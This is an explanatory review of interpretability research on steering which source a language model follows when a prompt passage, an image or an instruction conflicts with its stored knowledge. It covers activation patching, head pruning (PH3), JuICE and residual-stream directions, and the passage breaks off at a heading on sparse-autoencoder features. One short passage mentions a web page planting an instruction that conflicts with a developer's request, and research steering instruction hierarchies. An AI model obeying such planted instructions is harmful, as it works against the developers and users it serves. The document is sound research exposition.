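# Controlling which source a model trusts by steering its internal components

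## Conflicting sources and how researchers reach inside a model

A language model can base an answer on several sources, such as what it learned in training, a passage in the prompt, an image, a caption, or an instruction. These sources sometimes conflict. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have found that they can change which source the answer follows by editing the model's internal activations while it runs. This technique, called steering, does not change the model's weights, so its effect ends when the editing stops.

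*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) bases its experiments on source conflicts, cases in which two sources support different answers to the same question. For example, a prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is London" and then the question "What is the capital of France?" The passage supports "London", while the model's stored knowledge, the facts held in its weights, supports "Paris". Many papers call stored knowledge parametric memory, or the prior. The right answer depends on whether the user wants to know what the passage claims or what the capital actually is.

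### Kinds of source conflict

In the France case, a passage conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. Such conflicts come up in retrieval-augmented generation, where software fetches documents and puts them into the prompt before the model answers. Which source the model follows depends heavily on how the passage is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier results that look contradictory. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Models followed the passage about 96% of the time when Xie and colleagues used fluent, newly written ones. Jeripity Venkata argues that swapping a name makes a passage less plausible because the rest of the text still fits the original name. The paper bases this explanation on the earlier experiments and does not test it directly.

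An image can also contradict its caption. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) test this on a model that accepts both pictures and text. For example, they give it a photo of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", then ask either what the image shows or what the caption says. They pick the false label at random from the other classes in a standard image dataset, so many of the mismatches are crude, such as a car with a caption about a horse.

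An image can also contradict a model's stored knowledge. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) introduced a dataset of pictures that clash with what people know about an object's colour or size. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) use its colour pictures, including one of a blue strawberry, in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. The correct answer to "What color is this strawberry here?" is blue, and the correct answer to "What color is a strawberry usually?" is red. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) use prompts that don't indicate whether to rely on the image or on stored knowledge. For example, they show the model a wolf howling at the sun and let it continue the sentence "The wolf is howling at the".

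A fourth kind keeps the claim fixed and varies its stated authority. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) compares "The grass is definitely purple" with "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". The model's stored knowledge supports "green" in both cases, so any difference in how often it answers "purple" must come from the framing. Deferring to a cited source may not be the same as agreeing with the user, and *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) estimates a separate direction for each.

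Finally, a trusted instruction can conflict with an untrusted one. For example, a developer may ask the model to summarize a web page that contains an instruction to do something else. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) steers selected components when instructions of different rank conflict. These conflicts are about what to do rather than what is true, and researchers cannot always reduce them to a choice between two words, as they can with Paris and London.

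### Reporting a source and trusting a source

Papers on source conflict often merge two questions. The first, instructed reporting, is whether the model can report what a source says when the prompt specifies that source (the target source). The second, unprompted trust, is which source the model's answer follows when the prompt doesn't specify one. Instructed reporting has a correct answer for every prompt, but unprompted trust has none until someone decides which source is reliable.

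Jeripity Venkata measured both in five models, using factual questions (mostly about films, books and other creative works), each paired with one sentence that asserts a wrong answer. The runs without an instruction cover 450 questions, and those with an instruction cover 100. The figures are the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | No instruction | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
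|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 100% | 51% |

Gemini and DeepSeek are two points apart without an instruction, but 59 points apart when the prompt says to set the document aside, so a model's default is a poor guide to how well it can override that default. The default also changes with context. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 84% of the time instead of 98% when it had already given its own answer in an earlier turn. In the last column, the prompt also warned that the document "may contain errors", so some of the drop may come from the warning rather than the instruction.

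A steering edit that helps a model report captions on request is not evidence that the model would pick the reliable source without being asked. Hua and colleagues study reporting on request, as do Lietzow and colleagues, while Ortu and colleagues study which source a model follows without instructions. Minder and colleagues start with explicit instructions ("Ignore the context", "Only listen to the context"), then remove them and try to set the source by steering alone.

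### The parts of a transformer

The models in all of these studies are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vision-language model also turns the image into tokens. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers (28 in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, 48 in the vision-language model Gemma3-12B). Every layer contains attention heads and an MLP block.

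Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as the residual stream. It is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far:

vector after a layer = vector before it + outputs of its attention heads + output of its MLP block

An attention head copies information from earlier positions into the current one. Its attention weights set how much it takes from each position, and separate matrices determine what information it takes and how it writes the result. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. In the France case, a researcher would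 compare the logit of "Paris" with the logit of "London".

Each layer only adds to the stream, so a researcher can scale or delete one term of the sum, or add a new one, and let the rest of the model run as usual. The stream has up to tens of thousands of dimensions in large models, while a single head works in perhaps 64 or 128. This leaves room for different information to lie along different directions. A direction is a line in the stream's space along which some property varies, such as how much the answer relies on the passage. A property may not vary along a single line, so researchers have to test this each time.

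### Reading and editing activations

A linear probe tests what information can be read from a model's activations, without changing the model. A researcher records an activation for many prompts, labels each prompt (for example, by whether the caption says "cat") and fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activation. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) gives the probability of the label as σ(x·w), where x is the activation, w is a learned list of weights and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activation's values is enough to extract the information. Hua and colleagues trained probes for the class in the image, the class in the caption and whether the two agree. All of them worked well in the late layers, even though the models' answers got worse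 when image and caption conflicted, so the models had the information and the problem was in how they used it.

Scaling multiplies a head's output by a constant α. At α = 1 nothing changes, at α = 0 the head's contribution disappears, and a negative α reverses it. Hua and colleagues tried values from −10 to 10. A related edit changes where a head attends instead of the size of its output. Ortu and colleagues multiply the attention that one group of heads gives to the image by 1 − λ, and the attention that another group gives to the text by 1 + λ.

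Vector addition changes the residual stream from x to x′ = x + αd. The vector d is often the difference between two average activations. Shih and colleagues subtract the average over low-authority prompts from the average over high-authority prompts. They compute d from prompts where the claim agrees with the model's stored knowledge, so d cannot simply encode the presence of a conflict, and then test it on prompts where the two conflict. The method's main weakness is that the researcher is free to choose α. A large α can push the stream to values that no ordinary prompt produces, and a change in the answer is then weak evidence about how the model normally works.

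Patching takes its new values from another run of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, and applied to the France question it goes like this:

1. Run the prompt with "Ignore the context", which should give "Paris", and save the activations. This is the donor run.
2. Run the same prompt with "Only listen to the context", which should give "London", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. This is the recipient run.
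3. See how far the answer has moved towards "Paris".

The passage and the question are identical in both runs, so a component that moves the answer must carry something about which source to follow. Other pairs of prompts isolate other things. Minder and colleagues change France to Italy in the question to find where the model computes the stored answer, and London to Rome in the passage to find where it computes the passage's answer. Lietzow and colleagues put the result on a scale:

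restoration = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Each term is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the donor run.

Patching can also replace much less than a whole component. Shih and colleagues exchange only the coordinate along one direction: x′ = x + (z_donor − z)s, where x is the activation, s is the direction scaled to length one, and z and z_donor are the coordinates of the original and donor activations along s. This resembles vector addition, but the size of the edit comes from a real prompt rather than the researcher, which makes it better evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour.

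Ablation removes a component's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Lietzow and colleagues use patching to test whether a component is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation to test whether it is necessary.

Patching and ablation can disagree about the same head. If either of two heads can deliver the answer alone, patching one restores the answer, but ablating one changes nothing because the other still delivers it. If the answer needs both heads, ablating either one breaks it, but patching only one restores nothing. Real models contain backup heads that take over when a researcher disables another head, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these compensate for about 70% of the loss. Ablating heads one at a time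 can therefore make an important head look minor.

All of these operations need access to the activations, so researchers run the experiments on open-weight models, mostly with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They can usually study commercial systems such as GPT-5.5 only through their answers.

### Why the last token

Most of these edits happen at a single position, the last token of the prompt. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives the usual justification that the last position is the only one with access to the entire input, and that the logits for the next token come from it. Searching one position instead of hundreds also takes less computation.

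Looking only at the last token is still a restriction. The model may already have done much of the processing at other positions, and Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that it could in principle first spread information from the image across them. The choice of position also affects which heads are found. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image, and about half of the top hundred changed when they measured attention from a different position.

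Scoring tends to be just as narrow. Hua and colleagues score only the first token of the answer, which may be just the "F" of "Frog", and exclude cases where both answers begin with the same token. Such a measure cannot show whether a longer answer would keep following the same source.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

When a paper reports that some head or direction "controls" the choice of source, it may mean any of four things.

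1. **A researcher can read the information out of the activations.** This can hold when editing the information does nothing. With a direction estimated on questions about states, Shih and colleagues could separate high-authority from low-authority prompts about countries almost perfectly, but exchanging values along it at any single layer barely changed the answers.

2. **Changing the component moves the answer (steerability).** This can hold for components that the model does not rely on. Kadir and Sonntag could redirect answers by forcing randomly chosen heads to attend to one part of an image, yet cutting such heads off from the image cost almost nothing.

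3. **The unedited model uses the component.** The evidence can be necessity, meaning that the behaviour fails without the component, or an exchange of naturally occurring values that reproduces the behaviour. This can hold on one task only. For Shih and colleagues, exchanging values along directions learned on questions about colours closed 74% of the gap between high- and low-authority prompts on colours, and 9% on questions about materials.

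4. **The effect transfers to another dataset, task, modality or model.** Each of these needs its own test. The authority directions that did poorly on materials had carried over well, within the colour task, from one way of expressing authority to another.

The items on the list are not successive steps, because a model can need a set of heads that is too redundant to steer, as Kadir and Sonntag point out. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result holds for the kind of prompts that produced it and may not hold for others. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) raises the open question of whether a direction found with one concept reflects something general about the model's behaviour or only a shortcut that works for that concept.

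## Attention heads that favour a passage or the model's memory

Early attempts to control which source a model follows targeted single attention heads, because heads carry words from the passage to the last token. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) created conflicts between the passage and the model's memory by pairing 248 countries with each other's capitals, which gave 62,992 prompts. For example, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it for the capital of Poland. They counted the answer as coming from memory if the generated sentence contained "Warsaw", and from the passage if it contained "London".

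To find the heads that mattered, Yu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the model's final matrix, which shows how much that head alone raises or lowers each word's logit. A head that raises "Warsaw" more than "London" is a memory head, and one that does the opposite is an in-context head (later papers say context head). They used 200 prompts to pick one head of each kind from the 384 in Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, and then scaled it.

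Steering the model towards the passage worked much better than steering it towards memory. Reversing the memory head with a negative multiplier raised the share of answers from the passage from 26% to 86% and cut the share from memory from 43% to 4%. The best setting for favouring memory raised the share of answers from memory only from 43% to 50%.

The large effect came partly from a change in the form of the answers. The unedited model often named neither city, usually repeating the country's name instead. After the edit, the number of answers beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those gave the passage's city. Yu and colleagues suspect that the edit makes the model copy the sentence in the prompt, which is a narrower effect than trusting the passage more.

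They also reused both heads, at the same strengths, on CounterFact, a dataset of facts on many topics, each with a false alternative. The edits failed there, as the model gave fewer passage answers, fewer stored answers, and more answers that matched neither. A likely reason is that the memory head's weights promote mostly place names and nationalities.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, a text-only study that preceded their work on images, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) had more success in pushing models towards stored knowledge. They took 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small followed the false statement 96% of the time. Two of its 144 heads supplied about 70% of the total push against the false answer, and both attended mainly to the word "Google". They favoured "Apple" by lowering the score of "Google"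 rather than by recalling who made the iPhone, so a head that favours the stored answer may not be retrieving it from memory.

Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five, which raised the share of stored answers from 4% to 50%. The same edit to three heads of Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. These are big changes from editing two or three numbers in the attention maps, but the models still followed the passage half the time. Ortu and colleagues chose the heads separately for each model and did not reuse them on a second dataset.

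### PH3: pruning one group of heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, worked with whole groups of heads rather than one or two. They first blocked the last token's attention to different parts of the prompt in GPT-2 XL. When the model answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital in the passage made the stored answer more likely, and blocking attention to the country's name in the passage made it less likely. The last token collected competing answers from different words, mostly in the middle and late layers. Their method, PH3 ("Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing"), removes heads that bring in the unwanted answer.

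PH3 scores heads with path patching, a form of patching that isolates one head's own contribution. For a prompt that says the capital of France is Rome, it measures a head's support for the passage as follows:

1. Run the prompt and record the activations of all heads.
2. Run it again with "Rome" replaced by a token that stands for an unknown word, and record the activations again.
3. Run the original prompt with every head frozen at its value from step 1, except the head under study, which gets its value from step 2.
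4. Measure how far the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris" falls.

context score = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in the original run − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in the patched run

Without the freezing, a change to one head would alter the heads after it, and the score would mix their effects. The memory score uses the same steps, except that step 2 hides "France" instead of "Rome", and the score measures the preference for "Paris" over "Rome".

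A head with a positive score supports that source, and one with a negative score works against it. PH3 pushes the model towards the passage by setting the heads with the most negative context scores to zero, and towards memory by setting those with the most negative memory scores to zero. Jin and colleagues use 200 development examples to choose how many heads to prune, and about 5% usually works well.

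Averaged over eight models on the capital-city questions, pruning for memory raised the memory usage rate (the share of all answers that match the model's memory) from 49.7% to 93.7%. A separate edit, pruning for context, raised the context usage rate from 50.3% to 88.8%. The paper's headline gains of 44.0% and 38.5% are these differences in percentage points. Each edit favours the same source on every prompt, whereas router heads, which later work found in vision-language models, favour whichever source the prompt specifies. The test includes only questions that the model answers correctly without a passage, so the figures do not show what happens when its stored knowledge is wrong.

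Jin and colleagues scored heads using only the capital-city data, then tested the pruned models on other datasets. The table shows their results as percentage usage rates before and after pruning, averaged over the eight models.

| Dataset | Memory, pruned for memory | Context, pruned for context |
|---|---|---|
| World Capital (heads scored here) | 50 → 94 | 50 → 89 |
| Official Language | 27 → 71 | 73 → 87 |
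| Country | 37 → 55 | 62 → 88 |
| Continent | 28 → 55 | 72 → 79 |

The heads carry over, although the gain towards memory drops from 44 points to 17 on questions about which country a city is in. Every dataset in the table asks about countries, cities or languages, so Jin and colleagues go too far in concluding that they found universal memory and context heads.

They also rewrote the passages in the style of a document. LLaMA2-7B followed these rewritten passages 4% of the time, and pruning raised this to 73%. They then gave three models five retrieved passages for each question in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Pruning alone raised recall by about 5 points on average. The paper's figure of 6.2 points matches pruning combined with an instruction to use the passage.

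Instructions alone worked poorly in these older models. Telling GPT-2 XL to rely on its memory cut its use of stored knowledge from 59% to 12.5%. However, Jin and colleagues did not measure how pruning affects the model's other abilities.

### Heads that carry both sources

PH3 assumes that a head serves either memory or the passage. Li, Chen and Tong argue in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) that influential heads contribute to both, which they call superposition. They tested heads on two kinds of conflict. In a substitution conflict, one sentence states a false answer, as in the earlier studies. In a coherent conflict, a paragraph elaborates on the false answer, for example by describing Beijing as the cultural and political heart of France.

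Four heads in Gemma-2b count as memory heads by PH3's logic, because their removal most increased the probability of the passage's answer in substitution conflicts. In coherent conflicts, two of the four had the opposite effect. Removing one of them raised the probability of the passage's answer by 0.13 with a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 with a false paragraph. Pruning that head would therefore damage the model's use of longer passages.

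This experiment shows that a head's role depends on the prompt, but it doesn't directly show one head delivering both answers at the same time. Results on prompts without a passage give some further support. When Li and colleagues used PH3 to push Gemma-2b towards memory, its average accuracy on these prompts fell from 78% to 61%, so the heads that PH3 removed had also been helping the model recall facts. Llama 2 lost only 2 points and Llama 3 gained 2, so the effect varies a lot between models.

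Pruning more heads at once can make the intervention less effective. In Gemma-2b, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03 in coherent conflicts before pruning. Removing the best single head raised it to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14, even though each of these heads helps when removed alone. Li and colleagues think that removing early heads changes the input to later ones, which then behave differently from when they were scored.

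### JuICE: running the model twice

Their alternative, JuICE (for "Just Run Twice"), tries to fix both problems. It selects heads using only four examples. Each example appears with no conflict, with a substitution conflict and with a coherent conflict. For every head, JuICE scales the output up and down and records how much the probability of the wanted answer changes. It discards any head with a negative total for any of the three prompt types, which removes heads that help with sentences but hurt with paragraphs. It then adds up each remaining head's scores and keeps the top 5 heads in smaller models or the top 10 in larger ones. It runs this selection once for heads to strengthen and once for heads to weaken.

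At test time, each prompt goes through the model twice. In the first run, JuICE changes nothing and saves the outputs of the chosen heads. In the second run, it adds a scaled copy of each saved output to what that head now produces:

new output = output in the second run + β × output saved from the first run

The factor β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. Li and colleagues tune it on validation data. If JuICE scaled the heads within a single run, both terms would use that run's output, which edits in earlier layers may already have changed. The saved output comes from the unedited model, the condition in which JuICE scored the head.

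### Why one head might learn both jobs

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical account of why heads mix sources. They train a toy transformer with two layers and one head per layer on two tasks. In the fact recall task, a subject appears somewhere among filler tokens, and the model has to give the answer that belongs to that subject. In the copying task, a trigger token appears once earlier in the sequence and again at the end, and the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. Fact recall sequences end with the same trigger token, so the last token doesn't indicate which task the model is doing.

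One set of weights can solve both tasks. The head in the first layer tells each position which token came before it, so that the head in the second layer can find the token after the trigger. The second head's weights are a sum of parts for the two tasks:

- where it attends: C₁ × (the token after the trigger) + C₂ × (the subject)
- what it writes: C₃ × (a copy of the token) + C₄ × (the subject's stored answer)

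In training, each sequence contains material for one task only. A source conflict is a sequence with both a subject and an earlier trigger. The second head then responds to both, and the model gives the stored answer if

exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

and the copied answer otherwise. The exponentials come from the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce such a second head, but only in a simplified model in which the first layer already works, attention has no softmax and the token vectors are all perpendicular to each other. The proof makes mixed heads plausible. It is not evidence that the heads in Gemma or Llama formed this way.

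The toy model also shows why a second run could help. Suppose the model outputs the copied token, but the user wants the stored answer. Both heads look like context heads, so a pruning method removes both, and the stored answer is lost with the second head. If only the first head is removed, the second can no longer find the token after the trigger, so it attends to the subject and produces the stored answer. JuICE subtracts the second head's output from the first run, which was the copied token, and keeps its new output.

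### Results on 11 datasets

Li and colleagues tested JuICE on six models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used six datasets to test whether a model keeps to its stored knowledge despite a false passage. They chose the heads using one of these datasets, World Capital, and reused them on the other five. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for substitution conflicts and the second for coherent conflicts. "Instruction" means a prompt that tells the unedited model to ignore the passage. PH3 is the version with 200 development examples.

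| Dataset | Unedited, no passage | Unedited | Instruction | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital (heads chosen here) | 93 | 23 / 1 | 42 / 20 | 86 / 75 | 94 / 94 |
| Official Language | 96 | 45 / 1 | 53 / 22 | 88 / 72 | 93 / 91 |
| Athlete Sport | 84 | 28 / 0 | 45 / 4 | 69 / 24 | 79 / 72 |
| Book Author | 57 | 14 / 0 | 31 / 5 | 59 / 28 | 79 / 73 |
| Company Headquarter | 63 | 5 / 1 | 17 / 3 | 43 / 23 | 58 / 51 |
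| Company Founder | 46 | 8 / 0 | 13 / 5 | 33 / 21 | 43 / 41 |

PH3 still works on official languages but does much worse on athletes, books and companies, especially with coherent paragraphs. This fits the suspicion that its heads are partly specific to geography. JuICE comes much closer to the accuracy that the unedited models reach with no passage. On company founders, it reaches 43%, compared with 46% for the unedited models.

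The results for book authors are odd because JuICE scores higher with a false passage than the unedited models score without one. The false passage probably shows the model what form the answer should take. If so, some of the measured gain comes from the answer's format rather than the choice of source, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

JuICE did much worse in some cases than its average accuracy. It reached only 2% in Phi-2 on company headquarters with coherent paragraphs, and PH3 was about a point better overall on substitution conflicts in Olmo-7b. JuICE is also sensitive to the wording of prompts. Its average accuracy in Llama 3 fell from 84% to 71% on substitution conflicts, and from 85% to 71% on coherent ones, when the prompts were randomly chosen paraphrases.

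Li and colleagues also tested a version of JuICE that selects heads the same way but runs the model only once. On coherent conflicts, averaged over all models and datasets, PH3 scored 40%, the single-run version 59% and JuICE 70%. The single-run version's 19-point gain over PH3 probably comes from selecting consistent heads, although it also scales heads instead of deleting them. The second run adds another 11 points.

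The other five datasets test steering the other way, towards the text in the prompt. NQ-Swap pairs real search queries with passages in which the answer has been swapped. The other four come from Memo-Trap, whose prompts call for unexpected endings or answers, such as finishing "Better late than" with "early". Li and colleagues chose the heads using Proverb Ending and reused them on the rest. They added another baseline, contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without the context and amplifies the difference. The table again averages accuracy over the six models.

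| Dataset | Unedited | Contrastive decoding | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverb Ending (heads chosen here) | 28 | 32 | 51 | 66 |
| Hate Speech Ending | 66 | 72 | 75 | 85 |
| History of Science QA | 41 | 36 | 47 | 53 |
| Proverb Translation | 51 | 54 | 59 | 59 |
| NQ-Swap | 22 | 40 | 32 | 36 |

JuICE gains 39 points on the dataset used to choose its heads and between 8 and 19 points on the others. On NQ-Swap, the closest of the five to retrieval-augmented generation, contrastive decoding does better than JuICE on average and doesn't require a search for heads. The evidence that these heads transfer is therefore much stronger for making a model ignore a false passage than for making it follow the passage it is given.

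### New heads for every model

None of these studies reused the heads found in one model in another model. Yu and colleagues' memory head is in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4b and layer 17 of Pythia-2.8b, and they had to search for it separately in each model. Jin and colleagues use "cross-model generalization" to mean that the same procedure finds useful heads in eight models.

Even the procedure may depend on the model. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced Ortu and colleagues' findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialization among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering heads may still give control in such a model, since JuICE worked well in a Llama 3 model of the same size by editing a group of heads tested on several kinds of prompt.

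## Directions and sparse features that set how far a model follows a passage

Minder and colleagues looked for a single direction in the residual stream whose coordinate determines which source the answer follows. If such a direction exists, a researcher can raise that coordinate to get the passage's answer and lower it to get the stored one. This would be simpler than PH3, which prunes a different group of heads for each source.

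### A task with two right answers

The search needed a model that reliably switches sources on request, so that its activations differ depending on which source it uses. Minder and colleagues show the model every passage and question twice, once with an instruction to ignore the passage and once with an instruction to rely only on it. For example, one passage describes Bamako as the capital of Lima. The model should complete "Bamako, the capital of" with "Mali" when told to ignore the passage and with "Lima" when told to rely on it. The passages come from BaseFakepedia, a dataset of convincing text that a language model wrote around 23 kinds of false facts.

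They score the model by pair accuracy, the share of passage-question pairs it answers correctly under both instructions. A model that always copies from the passage is right on half the prompts but has a pair accuracy of 0%. A model that is right 90% of the time under each instruction has a pair accuracy between 80% and 90%, depending on whether its errors fall on the same questions. Pair accuracy is stricter than the usage rates that Jin and colleagues reported for PH3 because it requires control in both directions on the same question.

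The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned its attention weights on 2,048 examples, which raised pair accuracy on new questions of the same kind to between 90% and 95%. Putting ten solved examples in the prompt, without any training, gave about 88%. The researchers also tried stating the request as a number, "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1". A model trained on the numbers also followed the worded instructions, but one trained on the words did poorly with the numbers.

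### Searching for the layer

To find where in the fine-tuned model to look, Minder and colleagues then patch the attention output of whole layers at the last token, from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. The model's 32 layers can be combined into more than four billion sets, but the number of runs their search needs grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

To follow the answer as it forms, the search uses a patchscope, a method that makes the model itself translate a vector from a middle layer into the word it best represents. The search then goes as follows:

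1. Patch the first layer, then the first two, and so on, until the donor run's answer has a probability of at least 85% at some layer. This sets the end of the range.
2. Drop layers from the start of the range for as long as that probability holds up.
3. If later layers suppress the donor's answer again, patch those too, until the donor's answer leads the recipient's by 30 percentage points at the output.

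Patching layers 12 to 16 switched the model from the passage's answer to its stored answer, and vice versa. These layers seem to record which source the prompt specifies, and later layers then retrieve the matching answer. The passage's answer had a low probability until after layer 24, and patching layers 12 to 16 between prompts with different stored answers didn't transfer the new stored answer. Transferring it also required patching layers 17, 18 and 24. Minder and colleagues looked for their direction in the residual stream after layer 16, the last layer in the 12 to 16 range.

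### Learning the direction and setting its value

The direction is a list u of 4,096 numbers, scaled to length one. The projection P = uuᵀ picks out the part of an activation h that lies along u:

Ph = (u·h)u

The rest of the activation is (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. To learn u, Minder and colleagues freeze the model and run it twice, changing only the instruction. They replace the part of one run's activation that lies along u (the recipient) with the same part from the other run (the donor), as Shih and colleagues did with their authority direction.

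Training then adjusts u to make the donor's answer as likely as possible. Because u is trained to change the answer, success on similar prompts is expected. The stronger evidence comes from prompts and models not used in the training.

For steering, a constant c replaces the donor's value, and the prompt no longer contains an instruction:

h′ = (I − P)h + c·u

Take an activation with only two dimensions, h = (2, 1), and a direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The coordinate along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part along u is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). The edit keeps the remainder and adds a new part:

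- c = 6 (follow the passage): (0.8, −0.6) + (3.6, 4.8) = (4.4, 4.2)
- c = −6 (follow stored knowledge): (0.8, −0.6) − (3.6, 4.8) = (−2.8, −5.4)

This edit moves every activation to the same coordinate, unlike vector addition, so it shifts a prompt's activation less towards the passage when the activation is already further in that direction.

Minder and colleagues used a validation set to choose 6 for the passage and −6 for stored knowledge, and these values apply only to this model family. For Mistral-7B, the values are −5 for the passage and 5 for stored knowledge. The reversed sign doesn't matter, because u and −u give the same projection. For Gemma-2-9B, the values are 150 and −100, so the two settings can also differ in size.

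### How well one number works

In the fine-tuned model, changing one coordinate at one layer recovers most of the effect of the written instruction. Pair accuracy was 83% with steering alone, compared with 95% with instructions alone.

The same u also worked in versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had not been trained on the task. In the original instruct model, steering reached 73%, well above what the model scored with written instructions, so it is unlikely that fine-tuning created the direction from nothing. In the base model, which has had no instruction training, steering scored 0% without solved examples in the prompt, but with ten examples it scored higher than both the base model with instructions and the steered fine-tuned model.

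Minder and colleagues attribute the 0% to the base model's lack of instruction training. The result with examples fits this explanation, since the direction clearly has an effect in the base model once examples establish what kind of answer is expected. Steering was also fairly ineffective in a base model fine-tuned on the task. They suspect this is because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found u.

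They also compared the average coordinate along u under the two instructions in several versions of Llama. Versions with a larger gap between the two averages did better at the task, with a correlation of 0.908. In Mistral and Gemma the correlations were above 0.87. This is evidence that the unedited models use the direction, although a correlation over a handful of versions can't rule out that better models separate the two instructions more sharply everywhere.

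Calling the direction "fundamental", as the paper does, is fair only within a model family. Minder and colleagues repeated the whole search for Mistral and Gemma and learned a new u for each. In both families, the direction learned on the fine-tuned model also worked in the original instruct and base models.

### Multi-hop questions and arithmetic

The training questions all came from BaseFakepedia, but Minder and colleagues also tested the direction on two other datasets. The first requires an extra step of reasoning. For example, a prompt states that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, then asks which country Tunis is in. The second is arithmetic with redefined numbers. The stored answer to (5 + 1)/2 is 3, but a passage that redefines 5 as 9 changes the answer to 5.

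Steering did about as well as written instructions on both datasets, and sometimes better, so the direction isn't tied to the encyclopedic facts it came from. The comparison makes steering look somewhat better than it is, because the models had also become worse at following the instructions. On the multi-hop questions, accuracy with instructions fell mildly for the fine-tuned model and much more for the model with ten examples. On arithmetic, it fell considerably for both.

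Steering towards the passage worked best when the model could copy the answer directly. The models did better with a passage containing (5 + 1)/2 = 7, which gives the answer, than with one containing 5 + 1 = 8, which leaves a division to do. Fine-tuning had the same weakness, so the direction may not be the cause. Still, the good results mostly concern switching between a word in the prompt and a word in memory, and are much weaker evidence about reasoning from a premise that the model would otherwise reject.

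### Splitting an activation into features

A single direction may also carry properties unrelated to the choice of source. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this with SpARE, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a very long list.

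The autoencoders for Llama 3 turn the 4,096 numbers of an activation h into 131,072 feature values, nearly all of them zero and none negative. An encoder computes the values z₁, z₂ and so on, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + b

Each f is a fixed direction, and b is a constant vector. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close to the original as possible while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one recognizable property, so that they can change that property without changing the others.

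To find the relevant features, Zhao and colleagues give the model questions with false passages and don't tell it which source to use. In one example, the passage says that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, wrote the song "Shake It Off", and the question asks who wrote it. They group the prompts by whether the model answers from the passage ("Geoffrey Hinton") or from memory ("Taylor Swift"). The features therefore come from the model's own choices, whereas Minder and colleagues learned their direction from explicit instructions about which source to use.

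They then calculate the mutual information between each feature Z and the group Y:

I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z)P(y))]

The sum runs over the feature's possible values and the two groups. The result is 0 if the feature's value gives no information about the group, and it rises as the value becomes more informative. SpARE keeps the highest-scoring features and splits them into passage features and memory features, according to which group has the higher average value. In Gemma-2-9B, it keeps fewer than 0.05% of all features in the edited layers. The method needs activations from at least 128 examples to work well.

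### Editing only the chosen features

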